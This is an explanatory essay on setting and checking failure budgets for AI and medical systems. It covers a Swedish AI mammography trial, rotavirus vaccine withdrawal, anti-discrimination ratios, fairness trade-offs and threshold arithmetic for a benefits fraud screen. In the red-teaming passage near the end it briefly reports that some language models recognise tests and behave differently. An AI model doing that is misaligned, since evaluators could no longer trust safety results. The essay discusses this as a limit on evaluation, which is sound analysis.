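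Sweden normally has two radiologists read each mammogram, which takes a lot of scarce specialist time. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and on higher-risk images the software also marked suspicious areas.

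The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are breast cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. Some are not the radiologist's mistake because they grow after the mammogram. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, a safety analysis of the same trial, that about 20–30% of interval cancers in earlier studies had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous image.

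The margin was 20%, so the AI method could pass even if it truly led to as many as 20% more interval cancers. The rate under standard reading turned out to be 1.76 per 1,000 women, so the researchers would have accepted about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women screened.

The AI group had a lower rate, 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women. The ratio between the groups was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end was just below the limit of 1.20, so the AI method passed. The 12% reduction was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with an 18% increase. AI-supported screening detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% for standard reading, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

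Because the rule applied to the whole interval, the test was harder to pass than a 20% margin suggests. With equal rates in the two groups, the interval would have reached about 1.3 and the AI method would have failed. This is a good model for AI budgets because an operator with little data would need better results to get approval. Under a rule based on the average alone, the operator could benefit from having little data.

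The trial also set a minimum detection rate. After 80,000 women had enrolled, the researchers checked how many cancers each method was finding, and they could have halted the trial if the AI method found only 3 per 1,000 women. It found 6.1, against 5.1 for standard reading, and cut the number of readings by 44%. The minimum was low, because the existing programme found about 5 per 1,000. Radiologists could have missed nearly two in five of the cancers they usually found without the rate falling to 3 per 1,000. However, the researchers also monitored throughout the trial how many women were called back for further tests, because a drop could have been an early sign of missed cancers.

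Lång and colleagues explain the 20% margin only as a balance between radiologists' workload and the number of interval cancers. A different team could have chosen 10% or 30%. The margin also applied to the average across all the women in the trial, and the researchers did not record race or ethnicity. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), Barcelona radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez pointed out that without those data, nobody can tell how well the AI works across diverse populations.

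Margins are also hard to compare. *Annual versus less frequent mammographic surveillance*, a British trial of fewer mammograms for women who had had breast cancer surgery, set a margin of 3 percentage points on survival, which would allow up to 30 more breast cancer deaths per 1,000 women. The Swedish margin of 20% sounds looser but allowed only 0.35 more interval cancers per 1,000. The groups of women are very different, so this doesn't prove the British margin was too generous, but anyone who publishes a margin should also convert it into a number of people.

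Setting each version's failure limit relative to the previous version is a particular problem for software. If each version may have 20% more failures than the one before, three updates could raise the failure rate by 73% without any of them breaking the rule. Operators can avoid this by comparing every version with the original standard. Lång and colleagues plan something similar, storing the trial's mammograms so that they can test updated software against known outcomes.

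### Should AI match the human error rate?

A non-inferiority margin uses the existing human service as its standard, but many people want AI to do better than that. When a Copenhagen hospital began using AI to diagnose knee osteoarthritis from X-rays, the software misdiagnosed the first patient. The team then polled colleagues in the radiology department, including secretaries and administrators as well as radiologists (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023, *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*). The 44 people in the analysis would accept errors in 11.3% of cases from human readers but only 6.8% from AI.

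This was a small, informal phone poll in one department. The team excluded a 45th person, who would have accepted 80% errors from AI and 30% from humans. Including that person would make the averages about 8.4% and 11.7%, so the gap would shrink but not disappear. *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* later found the same attitude in interviews with Swedish women, who were much more willing to forgive a radiologist than an AI for missing a cancer because they expected people to make mistakes and technology to work.

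The stricter limit of 6.8% would have ruled out the Copenhagen software, even though it was about as accurate as the people doing the job. The software had an error rate of 13% in an earlier test, while human readers disagreed with experts in 10–14% of cases. Patients would have received no fewer wrong diagnoses, and radiologists would have had less time for complicated scans. Public expectations may be even less realistic. *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms* reports a representative German survey of 3,086 people, who underestimated how many errors software makes when predicting loan defaults and reoffending, and would accept even fewer errors than they estimated.

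The risk of systematic errors is a better reason for a stricter limit than a general distrust of machines. Two of the Swedish women noted that AI can make such errors, whereas one radiologist who misses a few cancers in a day does limited damage. In benefits decisions, caseworkers have different blind spots, so if one wrongly suspects a claimant, another may give that claimant a fair hearing. A model will usually repeat its mistake for every similar claimant. Another good reason is that human decisions can be a poor standard. If caseworkers wrongly accuse 5% of honest claimants, a fraud screen that does the same is non-inferior, even though it is far over the agency's limit.

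"The human rate" is also ambiguous. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, AI found cancer in 9.33 of every 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first human reader, but it also recalled 6.5% of women for more tests, compared with the reader's 5.5%. An operator needs to compare both kinds of error and check whether the AI's errors affect the same people as human errors did.

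The human rate works best as a minimum standard. An AI system that does worse needs a strong justification, such as faster treatment for the same patients. An operator should aim for a lower rate than the human one when the system's errors fall repeatedly on one group or when an easy fix is available.

### Withdrawal after approval

Some harms are too rare for ordinary trials to detect. RotaShield was the first vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in young children. In trials of RotaShield and similar vaccines, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed a bowel obstruction called intussusception, compared with 1 of 4,633 who received a placebo. The difference was not statistically significant, according to CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, so the manufacturer listed the condition as a possible side effect, and the vaccine went on sale in the United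 States in August 1998.

By July 1999 doctors and others had reported 15 cases among vaccinated infants, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended postponing use of the vaccine. Investigators estimated that the vaccine caused one or two extra cases per 10,000 infants. In October an advisory committee withdrew its recommendation to use the vaccine, and the manufacturer took it off the market.

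The committee had no preset limit to apply, and the vaccine's benefits were large. CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation* noted that rotavirus put more than 50,000 American children in hospital every year and killed 20–40. In trials, the vaccine had prevented nearly all hospital stays for rotavirus. Vaccinating all of the about four million infants born each year would have caused some 400 to 800 extra cases of intussusception, a type of bowel obstruction. But intussusception is serious, the infants were healthy, and the committee believed that oral rehydration could prevent most of the severe complications of rotavirus.

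The same rate could have been acceptable in countries where rotavirus did more damage, and the committee warned that its decision might not suit them. Even so, some poorer countries were reluctant to test a vaccine that the United States had abandoned (Yen, Healy and colleagues, 2016, *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*). Health authorities have since kept two newer vaccines that cause about 1 to 6 extra cases of intussusception per 100,000 infants. In Mexico, one of them prevented an estimated 663 deaths and caused 2 among the children born in a single year.

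US regulators then required trials of the newer vaccines to be large enough to rule out a risk as high as RotaShield's, which took 60,000 to 70,000 infants each. According to *Global Experience With Rotavirus Vaccines*, those trials still could not detect an increase smaller than 1 in 10,000, so only monitoring after approval revealed the newer vaccines' smaller risk. AI operators face the same problem with rare harms, and they can't rely on reports to find them all, because a claimant who never learns that software flagged her can't report it.

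### What makes these limits defensible

Cancer patients accept a 20–33% risk of severe toxicity, while American officials turned against a vaccine for healthy infants over a risk at least a thousand times smaller. Whether either limit is defensible depends mostly on how researchers and officials treat the people at risk.

In medicine, people who consent to a risk usually also stand to benefit. The thyroid patients agreed to the danger and hoped the treatment would help them. Consent was weaker in the mammography trial, where an ethics authority waived the need for written agreement, but the women received information with their invitations, and 127 of the first 80,160 opted out. The women in the trial also stood to gain from better screening.

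A benefits claimant cannot refuse the fraud screen without giving up the money, and an honest claimant gains little from being screened. The agency could offer an opt-out like the Swedish one and have a caseworker review the claim instead. Fraudsters would opt out too, so the caseworkers would have to be at least as good as the screen at catching them.

Chatbot users are closer to patients, because they choose the product and benefit from it. But users can click "accept" without understanding the terms, while patients in the thyroid trial had to understand the study before signing. Some people at risk never use the chatbot, such as someone a user harasses with its help.

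The other two safeguards, limits fixed beforehand and independent monitors, are easier to apply to AI. A benefits agency or a chatbot developer could publish a limit before release and give outsiders enough access to check whether the system stays within it. If they don't, they can choose the limit after seeing the results, and they alone decide whether the system has exceeded it.

Medicine often leaves monitoring to the sponsor's discretion. FDA's draft guide *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) is meant to help sponsors decide when a committee would be useful. Hall Render notes that US drug regulations require one only for emergency research on patients who cannot give consent. By the same reasoning, a benefits agency whose claimants can't realistically refuse needs an outside board more than a drug company whose volunteers have all consented.

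## What numerical limits on unequal outcomes exist, and why can they not all be met at once?

Limits in safety regulation and medicine mostly cap total harm. Anti-discrimination law deals with differences in outcomes between groups, and it contains few numerical limits. The best known is the American four-fifths rule, which federal officials have used since 1978 to decide when a gap in hiring rates needs explaining. New York City requires employers to publish similar ratios, Colorado has drafted tests for insurers, and EU equality law has no fixed figure. Whatever limit is set, an imperfect system mathematically can't treat groups equally by every reasonable measure when their base rates differ.

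### The four-fifths rule

Suppose an employer hires 60% of the men who apply and 45% of the women, so the ratio of the lower rate to the higher is 0.75. Under regulations enforced by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of "adverse impact" on a race, sex or ethnic group. Four agencies adopted this threshold in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. It applies to interviews and written tests, so it also covers hiring algorithms.

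An employer that falls below 0.8 has to produce evidence that its procedure is valid, for example that high scorers do the job better. If the evidence is good enough, the employer may keep the procedure, even at a ratio of 0.5. The rule resembles a failure budget in that it sets a threshold and a consequence for falling below it, but it doesn't count failures, because a hiring rate of 45% doesn't show how many of the rejected women should have got the job.

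EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification* describes the four-fifths ratio as a "rule of thumb", not a legal definition. It adds that the rule does not permit discrimination of up to 20%, because a smaller gap can still be unlawful. The underlying statute, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, contains no ratio. A claimant must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact, meaning a disproportionate effect on a protected group. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the claimant can win by identifying an equally effective alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

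An employer could also reach 0.8 by cutting the men's hiring rate from 60% to 56% without hiring any more women, which is known as levelling down. And the EEOC doesn't require comparisons of subgroups such as Black women, on the theory that a neutral procedure is unlikely to disadvantage only a subgroup. Suppose 100 people apply from each of four groups, and the employer hires 50 white men, 60 white women, 60 Black men and 40 Black women. The ratios of women's hiring rate to men's and of Black applicants' rate to white applicants' are both 0.91, above the 0.8 threshold, but Black women are hired at only two-thirds the rate of white women.

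### Sample size and framing

A significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. By convention, the gap is significant if that would happen less than 5% of the time. Either this test or the four-fifths rule can flag a gap that the other does not.

| Applicants in each group | Selection rates | Ratio | Four-fifths rule | Significance test |
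| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 60% and 45% | 0.75 | Fails | Not significant |
| 200 | 60% and 45% | 0.75 | Fails | Significant |
| 10,000 | 50% and 48% | 0.96 | Passes | Significant |

The Guidelines allow for both kinds of disagreement. A gap that passes the four-fifths rule can still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a gap that fails may not count if the numbers are small. In one of EEOC's examples, an employer hires 3 of 20 men and 1 of 10 women. The ratio is 0.67, but the agencies wouldn't demand evidence of validity based on four hires. EEOC relies mainly on the ratio because a significance test usually misses even large real differences when an employer hires few people. A lack of data therefore helps the employer in borderline cases, whereas in the Swedish mammography trial it would have counted against the AI.

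The ratio also depends on which outcome the operator counts. If a lender approves 99% of one group and 97% of another, the ratio is 0.98 and the lender easily passes the four-fifths rule. But the lender refuses 3% of the second group and 1% of the first, which is three times the rate. Any process that accepts at least 80% of every group passes the rule, however unequal its refusal rates are.

The EEOC recognised this problem early on, using the example of an employer that rejects everyone with an arrest record. It assumed that this policy would disqualify 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of other white people. The ratio of the acceptance rates is 0.94, but Hispanic people are two and a half times as likely to be rejected. The EEOC said the agencies would still treat this as adverse impact. Fraud screens have the same problem because they also clear most people.

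One alternative is to limit the difference in percentage points, which is the same whether we compare approvals or refusals. In the lending example, the difference is two points. However, such a limit is lenient when the rates are low. Under the three-point limit in Gajjala's account, a company could wrongly flag 0.1% of one kind of merchant and 3% of another.

### New York City and Colorado

New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated tools that screen candidates for jobs or promotion. Before using one, an employer must get a bias audit, post a summary of the results and notify the candidates, as Fisher Phillips' *Happy Early New Year* (2022) explains. The audit reports the same kind of ratio as the four-fifths rule, but the law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law. A rejected candidate might still use the ratio as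 evidence in a lawsuit under another law.

The law has been in effect since July 2023, but Cunningham and Witt (2026) still described "significant enforcement gaps" this August, referring to a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller. The Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The auditors found that the city's consumer and worker protection department handled complaints inconsistently, did little proactive enforcement and reviewed bias audits inadequately. The department agreed to adopt most of the auditors' recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

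In September 2023, after a 2021 state law on unfair discrimination in insurance, the Colorado Division of Insurance published a draft testing rule for life insurers, *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*. Locke Lord's *Colorado Exposes Draft Life Insurance AI Data Testing Regulations for Unfair Discrimination* (2023) describes the draft, which had separate tests for approvals, premiums and the individual variables in a model. It also had a section on estimating race and ethnicity, which insurers don't usually record. Errors in those estimates would make it harder to measure the gap between groups.

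A separate regulation, the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025), requires insurers to have systems for remedying any unfair racial discrimination that the state's tests detect. But the state has never adopted the tests, so there is no official measurement to trigger this duty. ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* reports that life, car and health insurers therefore don't have to describe any such testing in their annual reports for now. New York City, by contrast, has a measurement but no limit.

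### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed the US government away from disparate-impact cases. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal funds. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, issued by the department's Office of Legal Counsel on 9 June 2026, concludes that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional and that an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose.

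Other agencies followed. In July the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) deleted the Guidelines from the federal government's own hiring rules. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that the department made a similar change for schools that month, and Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission stopped pursuing disparate impact cases in August. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that EEOC has sent its plan to rescind the Guidelines to the White House for review. EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective in January 2027, according to National Law Review, but EEOC had apparently not issued the rule by early December.

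The June opinion lacks the force of law (Crowell & Moring, *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so employees can still bring disparate-impact claims, though employers will probably use the opinion's arguments in their defense.

The Office of Legal Counsel opinion mainly argues that employers who fear liability will adjust their decisions by race until the disparity looks acceptable, and that this is itself discrimination. That concern matters for anyone who sets a limit on disparity. The opinion cites New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters after white candidates did better than others. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this violated Title VII.

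The Guidelines never required equal results, since an employer with a valid test could keep it. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that proving validity is so burdensome that changing the numbers is easier, and counts between 19 and 34 "essential" items of documentation for each type of study. That seems a fair criticism of the paperwork but a weaker one of the ratio, because employers would have much less reason to manipulate a good test's results if they could justify the test easily.

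### Why EU equality law has no fixed ratio

EU equality directives prohibit indirect discrimination, which occurs when an apparently neutral rule would put members of a protected group at "a particular disadvantage". Such a rule is still lawful if it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. A fixed ratio fits this definition badly because courts judge both the disadvantage and its justification case by case, and because the wording "would put" allows people to challenge a rule before anyone has collected statistics.

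In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the EU's Court of Justice considered a British rule that protected workers from unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met that condition, a ratio of 0.89. The court said this gap didn't appear large enough to be evidence of discrimination, but that a smaller gap could be if it persisted for a long time. It left the final decision to the British courts.

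This flexibility suits judges better than developers, who can't test a system in advance against a standard that depends on the case. The AI Act doesn't give developers a fixed standard either, because it leaves thresholds to providers. Bambauer and Zarsky (2025), in *Fair-Enough AI*, note that the Act requires both accuracy and protection against bias but doesn't say which has priority.

### Three kinds of equality

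Even a regulator willing to set a number would have to decide what should be equal. Suppose a court uses software that labels some defendants as likely to reoffend. The software could be equal between groups in at least three ways:

- Equal selection rates: it labels the same share of each group high risk.
- Equal error rates: people who would not reoffend are equally likely to get the label in each group (equal false positive rates), and people who would reoffend are equally likely to escape it (equal false negative rates).
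- Equal predictive value: among the people it labels high risk, the same share of each group goes on to reoffend.

The four-fifths rule uses selection rates. The other two measures were central to a dispute about COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk score. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both findings were correct and that the first followed from the second.

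### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova's proof uses an equation that holds for any system that sorts people into two categories:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and p is the group's base rate of reoffending. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of high-risk labels that are correct.

The equation follows from counting people:

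1. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the software catches p(1 − FNR)N of them.
2. For every correct label there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones. If 80% of labels are correct, that is 0.2 / 0.8, or one wrong label for every four correct ones.
3. Multiplying these gives the number of false positives.
4. Dividing by (1 − p)N, the number of people who do not reoffend, gives the false positive rate.

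Suppose the software has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 for both groups A and B, but 50% of group A reoffends and only 20% of group B. The equation gives a false positive rate of 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%, for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%, for group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffenders | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders caught | 400 | 160 |
| Others wrongly labelled high risk | 100 | 40 |
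| Share of labels that are correct | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |

So a person who does not reoffend is four times as likely to get the label in group A as in group B, although the label is equally reliable in both groups. To lower group A's false positive rate to 5% while keeping the PPV at 0.8, the software would have to miss 80% of group A's reoffenders. If it lowered the rate to 5% but kept the FNR at 0.2 instead, 94% of group A's labels would be correct, compared with 80% of group B's, and judges would have reason to treat the same label differently depending on the person's group.

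Equal selection rates are harder still to reconcile with the other measures, because even a perfect predictor would select 50% of group A and 20% of group B.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for numerical risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They required scores to match actual risk in each group, so that the average score equals the base rate. They also required the average score to be the same in both groups for people who don't reoffend (x) and for people who do (y). With the base rates above, 0.5x + 0.5y must equal 0.5, and 0.8x + 0.2y must equal 0.2. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. All three requirements can therefore be met only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal.

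### How large the conflict is in practice

These proofs concern exact equality, but a budget can allow some difference. If the base rates were 21% and 20%, the software in the example would have false positive rates of 5.3% and 5%, close enough for most budgets. In Chouldechova's COMPAS data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With equal PPV and FNR, that difference alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. COMPAS also missed a smaller share of reoffenders among Black defendants, which widened the gap in false positive rates.

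When the property is rare, even small differences in base rates matter. The fraud screen from the first section wrongly flags 5% of honest claimants when 1% of claims are fraudulent. If 2% of another nationality's claims were fraudulent, keeping the same PPV and FNR would mean wrongly flagging about 10% of that nationality's honest claimants, twice the rate.

Greater accuracy would reduce the number of people wrongly flagged. If the court software had a PPV of 0.95 and an FNR of 0.05, the false positive rates would fall to 5% and about 1.3%, though the ratio would still be four to one. Better data on base rates could also help, because courts observe arrests and convictions rather than crimes. If police watch one group more closely, its recorded base rate will be too high, and a label can be equally good at predicting arrests in both groups without being equally good at predicting crime.

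The proofs also allow a separate ceiling for each group. An agency can require a false positive rate of at most 0.5% for every nationality, and a sufficiently accurate screen will meet that limit. But one nationality could then have a rate of 0.1% and another 0.5%, so an agency that also cares about this fivefold gap needs a second limit.

### Choosing a measure

Operators shouldn't use the mathematical conflict between these limits to excuse disparities they could remove. Bambauer and Zarsky discuss a medical algorithm that used past spending on care to estimate how ill patients were. Black patients had often received less care for the same illness, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. Predicting need instead of spending could have made it fairer and more accurate. Operators face a real trade-off only after fixing mistakes of this kind.

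When these limits conflict, the choice between them should depend on what the system does to people. Equal selection rates make sense when an operator distributes opportunities, and a court settlement over Meta's housing ads limited differences in who saw them. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates hard to justify for predicting crime. False positive rates matter more when a system punishes people. In a simple model where a high-risk label adds 12 months to a sentence, false positive rates of 20% for group A and 5% for group B mean that people in group A who would not have reoffended serve 1.8 months more on average than those in group B.

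Bambauer and Zarsky argue that if the law sets no priority, an algorithm is "fair enough" when its developers have made the trade-offs deliberately and carefully. This standard is better than ignoring the trade-offs, but it is too weak, because a careful developer can still choose the measure on which its product looks best. Some critics think that none of these measures captures what is wrong with discrimination. At the very least, those who set a budget on disparity should name the measure before the results are in and defend that choice to the people it disadvantages.

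For the fraud screen, the agency might argue that honest claimants care most about their chance of being falsely accused, so it should hold that chance to 0.5% for every nationality. If the screen still caught 90% of fraud, about 35% of its flags would be wrong for the nationality with a 1% fraud rate, compared with 21% for the nationality with a 2% rate. The agency would have to tell its caseworkers about this difference and explain to claimants of the nationality with the lower fraud rate why it had accepted it.

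## How would a team calculate, check and enforce a budget for one system?

To run a failure budget, a team has to decide how bad each kind of error is, set a limit on errors, measure them reliably and act when there are too many. For example, a hypothetical benefits office, larger than the one in the earlier examples, uses software to screen 100,000 claims a year. Of these, 2,000 are improper, meaning the claimant isn't entitled to the money, and 98,000 are proper. The software estimates the probability that each claim is improper, and the office suspends payment on every claim it flags.

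### From costs to a decision threshold

Suppose the office judges a wrongful suspension to be nine times as bad as a missed improper payment. If a claim has probability p of being improper, the expected harm from suspending it is 9 × (1 − p), and the expected harm from leaving it alone is 1 × p. Suspension does less harm when p is greater than 9 × (1 − p), which means when p is above 0.9. The general rule is:

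Flag if p > cFP / (cFP + cFN)

cFP is the cost of a false positive and cFN is the cost of a false negative. With cFP = 9 and cFN = 1, the decision threshold is 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits the rule to Elkan, whose paper *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* also shows how to avoid choosing economically incoherent costs.

The result depends heavily on whose costs the office counts. If it counted only its own, a wrongful suspension might cost £50 in staff time and a missed improper payment £950. The threshold would then be 0.05, and the office would suspend people who were almost certainly entitled to their benefits. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a framework for deploying language models, argues that the cost of a failure should include the damage to everyone it affects. Otherwise a system can look efficient just because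 the people it harms are cheap to compensate.

The rule also requires calibrated scores, which means that about 90% of the claims with a score of 0.9 are improper. If only 70% of them are, suspending one causes an expected harm of 9 × 0.3 = 2.7, compared with 0.7 for leaving it alone. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, warns that poorly calibrated classifiers often do badly under standard decision rules. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that calibrated scores also let an operator work out how to move the threshold if the base rate or the harm from either kind of error changes.

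With calibrated scores and a threshold of 0.9, no more than about 10% of suspensions should be wrong, but the threshold doesn't cap the number of people harmed. If the screen caught all 2,000 improper claims, there could still be 222 wrongful suspensions. The office therefore also sets a budget of 1 wrongful suspension per 1,000 proper claims, or 98 people a year. If wrongful suspensions exceed that budget, the office can raise the threshold to 0.95, which is equivalent to treating a wrongful suspension as 19 times as bad as a missed improper payment.

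### Limits for each group and for severe harms

In its first year, the screen suspends 1,400 claims, 98 of them wrongly, so the office is just within its budget. But an ethnic minority that makes 10% of the proper claims suffers half of the wrongful suspensions.

| | Minority | Everyone else | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proper claims | 9,800 | 88,200 | 98,000 |
| Suspensions | 140 | 1,260 | 1,400 |
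| Wrongful suspensions | 49 | 49 | 98 |
| Wrongful suspensions per 1,000 proper claims | 5 | 0.56 | 1 |
| Share of suspensions that are wrong | 35% | 4% | 7% |

A proper claimant from the minority is nine times as likely as other proper claimants to lose payments. The last row suggests why. If the scores were accurate for a group, no more than about 10% of its suspensions would be wrong at a threshold of 0.9. The minority's share is much higher, so its scores must be far too high, even though the screen's scores look fine overall. The office counts each wrongful suspension as nine improper payments. By that weighting, the screen does this group more harm than good, because it stops 91 improper payments but makes 49 wrongful suspensions, which count as 441.

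The obvious remedy is to apply the limit to each group separately, as Abbas and colleagues recommend. A limit of one per 1,000 would allow 9 wrongful suspensions in the minority, and the office would be far over that. It couldn't meet this limit by wrongly suspending more people in the majority, as it could with a limit on the gap between groups.

To get under the ceiling, the office should look for the reason the screen exceeds it. The screen might, for example, be treating irregular working hours as a sign of fraud when many people in the minority work shifts. Correcting that would help every shift worker, whereas using a different threshold for each ethnic group could itself be unlawful discrimination.

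Group limits work less well for very small groups. If a group makes only 500 proper claims a year, a single wrongful suspension exceeds the limit. There is a 39% chance of at least one even if the true risk is exactly 1 in 1,000. The office could combine several years of figures for such groups and investigate each case individually in the meantime.

The total of 98 also counts every failure equally, though one claimant may get her money two days late while another is evicted. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, tries to solve this by counting a critical failure as 3, a high-severity one as 2, a medium one as 1 and a low one as 0.5. For decisions such as credit or medical triage, the budget is 1 weighted failure per 1,000 requests. It rises to 5 for customer service chatbots, 20 for internal tools and 100 for experiments. Bajaj links the strictest rate to the high-risk category of the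 EU's AI Act, though the Act sets no rate.

The weights make unlike harms interchangeable, so six late payments would count the same as an eviction. They are also too small for rare disasters to show up. At 100,000 requests a year, a system in the strictest class could have 33 critical failures without exceeding its budget. Bajaj says that an example credit system with one critical and one high-severity failure in 100,000 requests has used 50% of its budget and is at the "warning" level. By the paper's formula, it has used 5%, which counts as "healthy" and requires no action.

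Abbas and colleagues keep severe harms out of the cost calculation. Each kind of severe harm gets its own maximum probability, and efficiency gains elsewhere cannot compensate for exceeding it. They would also treat a harm as severe by default if it falls on people who did not accept the risk, as most benefits claimants did not. On this view, a team can use the nine-to-one ratio only to choose a threshold within these limits.

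The office could add a limit of 1 in 100,000 on wrongful suspensions that leave someone homeless or without money for food. Since it handles 98,000 proper claims a year, a single case would exceed the limit.

### How many clean cases are enough?

Before using the screen on real claimants, the office can test it on past claims that caseworkers have confirmed as proper. If the true rate of wrongful flags is r, the chance of seeing none in n randomly chosen claims is (1 − r)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/r. So if the office finds no wrongful flags in n claims, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

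| Limit | Clean cases needed |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |

The office would need more than three years of proper claims to test its limit on severe harms in this way. The limit for the minority is also hard to check, because a random sample of 3,000 proper claims would include only about 300 from the minority. Finding no failures among them would show only that the group's rate is below 1%, which is ten times the limit. To check the limit itself, the office would have to test 3,000 proper claims from the minority.

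Requiring a sample with no failures would also be a mistake, because a screen whose true failure rate is half the limit still has a 78% chance of at least one failure in 3,000 cases. With a sample of 10,000 cases, the office can accept up to four failures and still be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies similar arithmetic to AdvBench, a public set of 520 prompts for testing whether language models produce harmful output. If a model passes every prompt, that is good evidence that its harm rate is below 1%, though 299 prompts would be enough for that. But the result hardly distinguishes a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000, because a model with the higher rate is 77% as likely to pass every prompt as a model with the lower one. Kaur adds that the test cases must resemble real use, and that some models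 can recognise a test and behave differently.

For very rare harms, Kaur thinks developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other evidence. A deliberate attempt to provoke a failure can be much more informative than thousands of routine cases, provided it would usually succeed against an unsafe system and usually fail against a safe one. The benefits office could write valid but difficult claims, such as one from someone with three part-time jobs and foreign documents, and see whether the screen flags them. This could reveal a severe fault quickly, though it wouldn't show how often the fault occurs in practice.

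A budget covers only the harms the team listed, and some failures will be of a kind that nobody thought to test. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a useful supplement, a procedure for deciding when a system is ready for release based on the chance of meeting a failure that existing safeguards would not address.

Checking is easier once the screen is in use. Every wrongful suspension is among the 1,400 suspensions, so caseworkers can review all of those, about 27 a week, and don't need to sample the other claims.

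### When the grader makes mistakes

Many AI systems have no such short list of suspects. Suppose the office also uses a language model to write 100,000 letters a year to claimants, and allows at most 1 demeaning letter per 1,000. Any letter could be demeaning, and reading them all would take too long, so the office has another AI model grade them. This grader has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it catches 90% of demeaning letters, and a specificity of 99%, meaning it passes 99% of acceptable ones.

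If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, then 10 of the 100,000 letters are demeaning. The grader catches 9 of them but also flags 1% of the 99,990 acceptable letters, which is about 1,000. The measured rate is therefore about 1%, ten times the limit, even though the true rate is a tenth of the limit.

If the office knows how often the grader errs, it can correct the reported rate with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

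True rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula by writing the reported rate as the sum of the failures the grader catches and the acceptable cases it wrongly flags, then solving for the true rate. In this case the formula gives (0.01009 + 0.99 − 1) / 0.89, or about 0.0001, which is correct.

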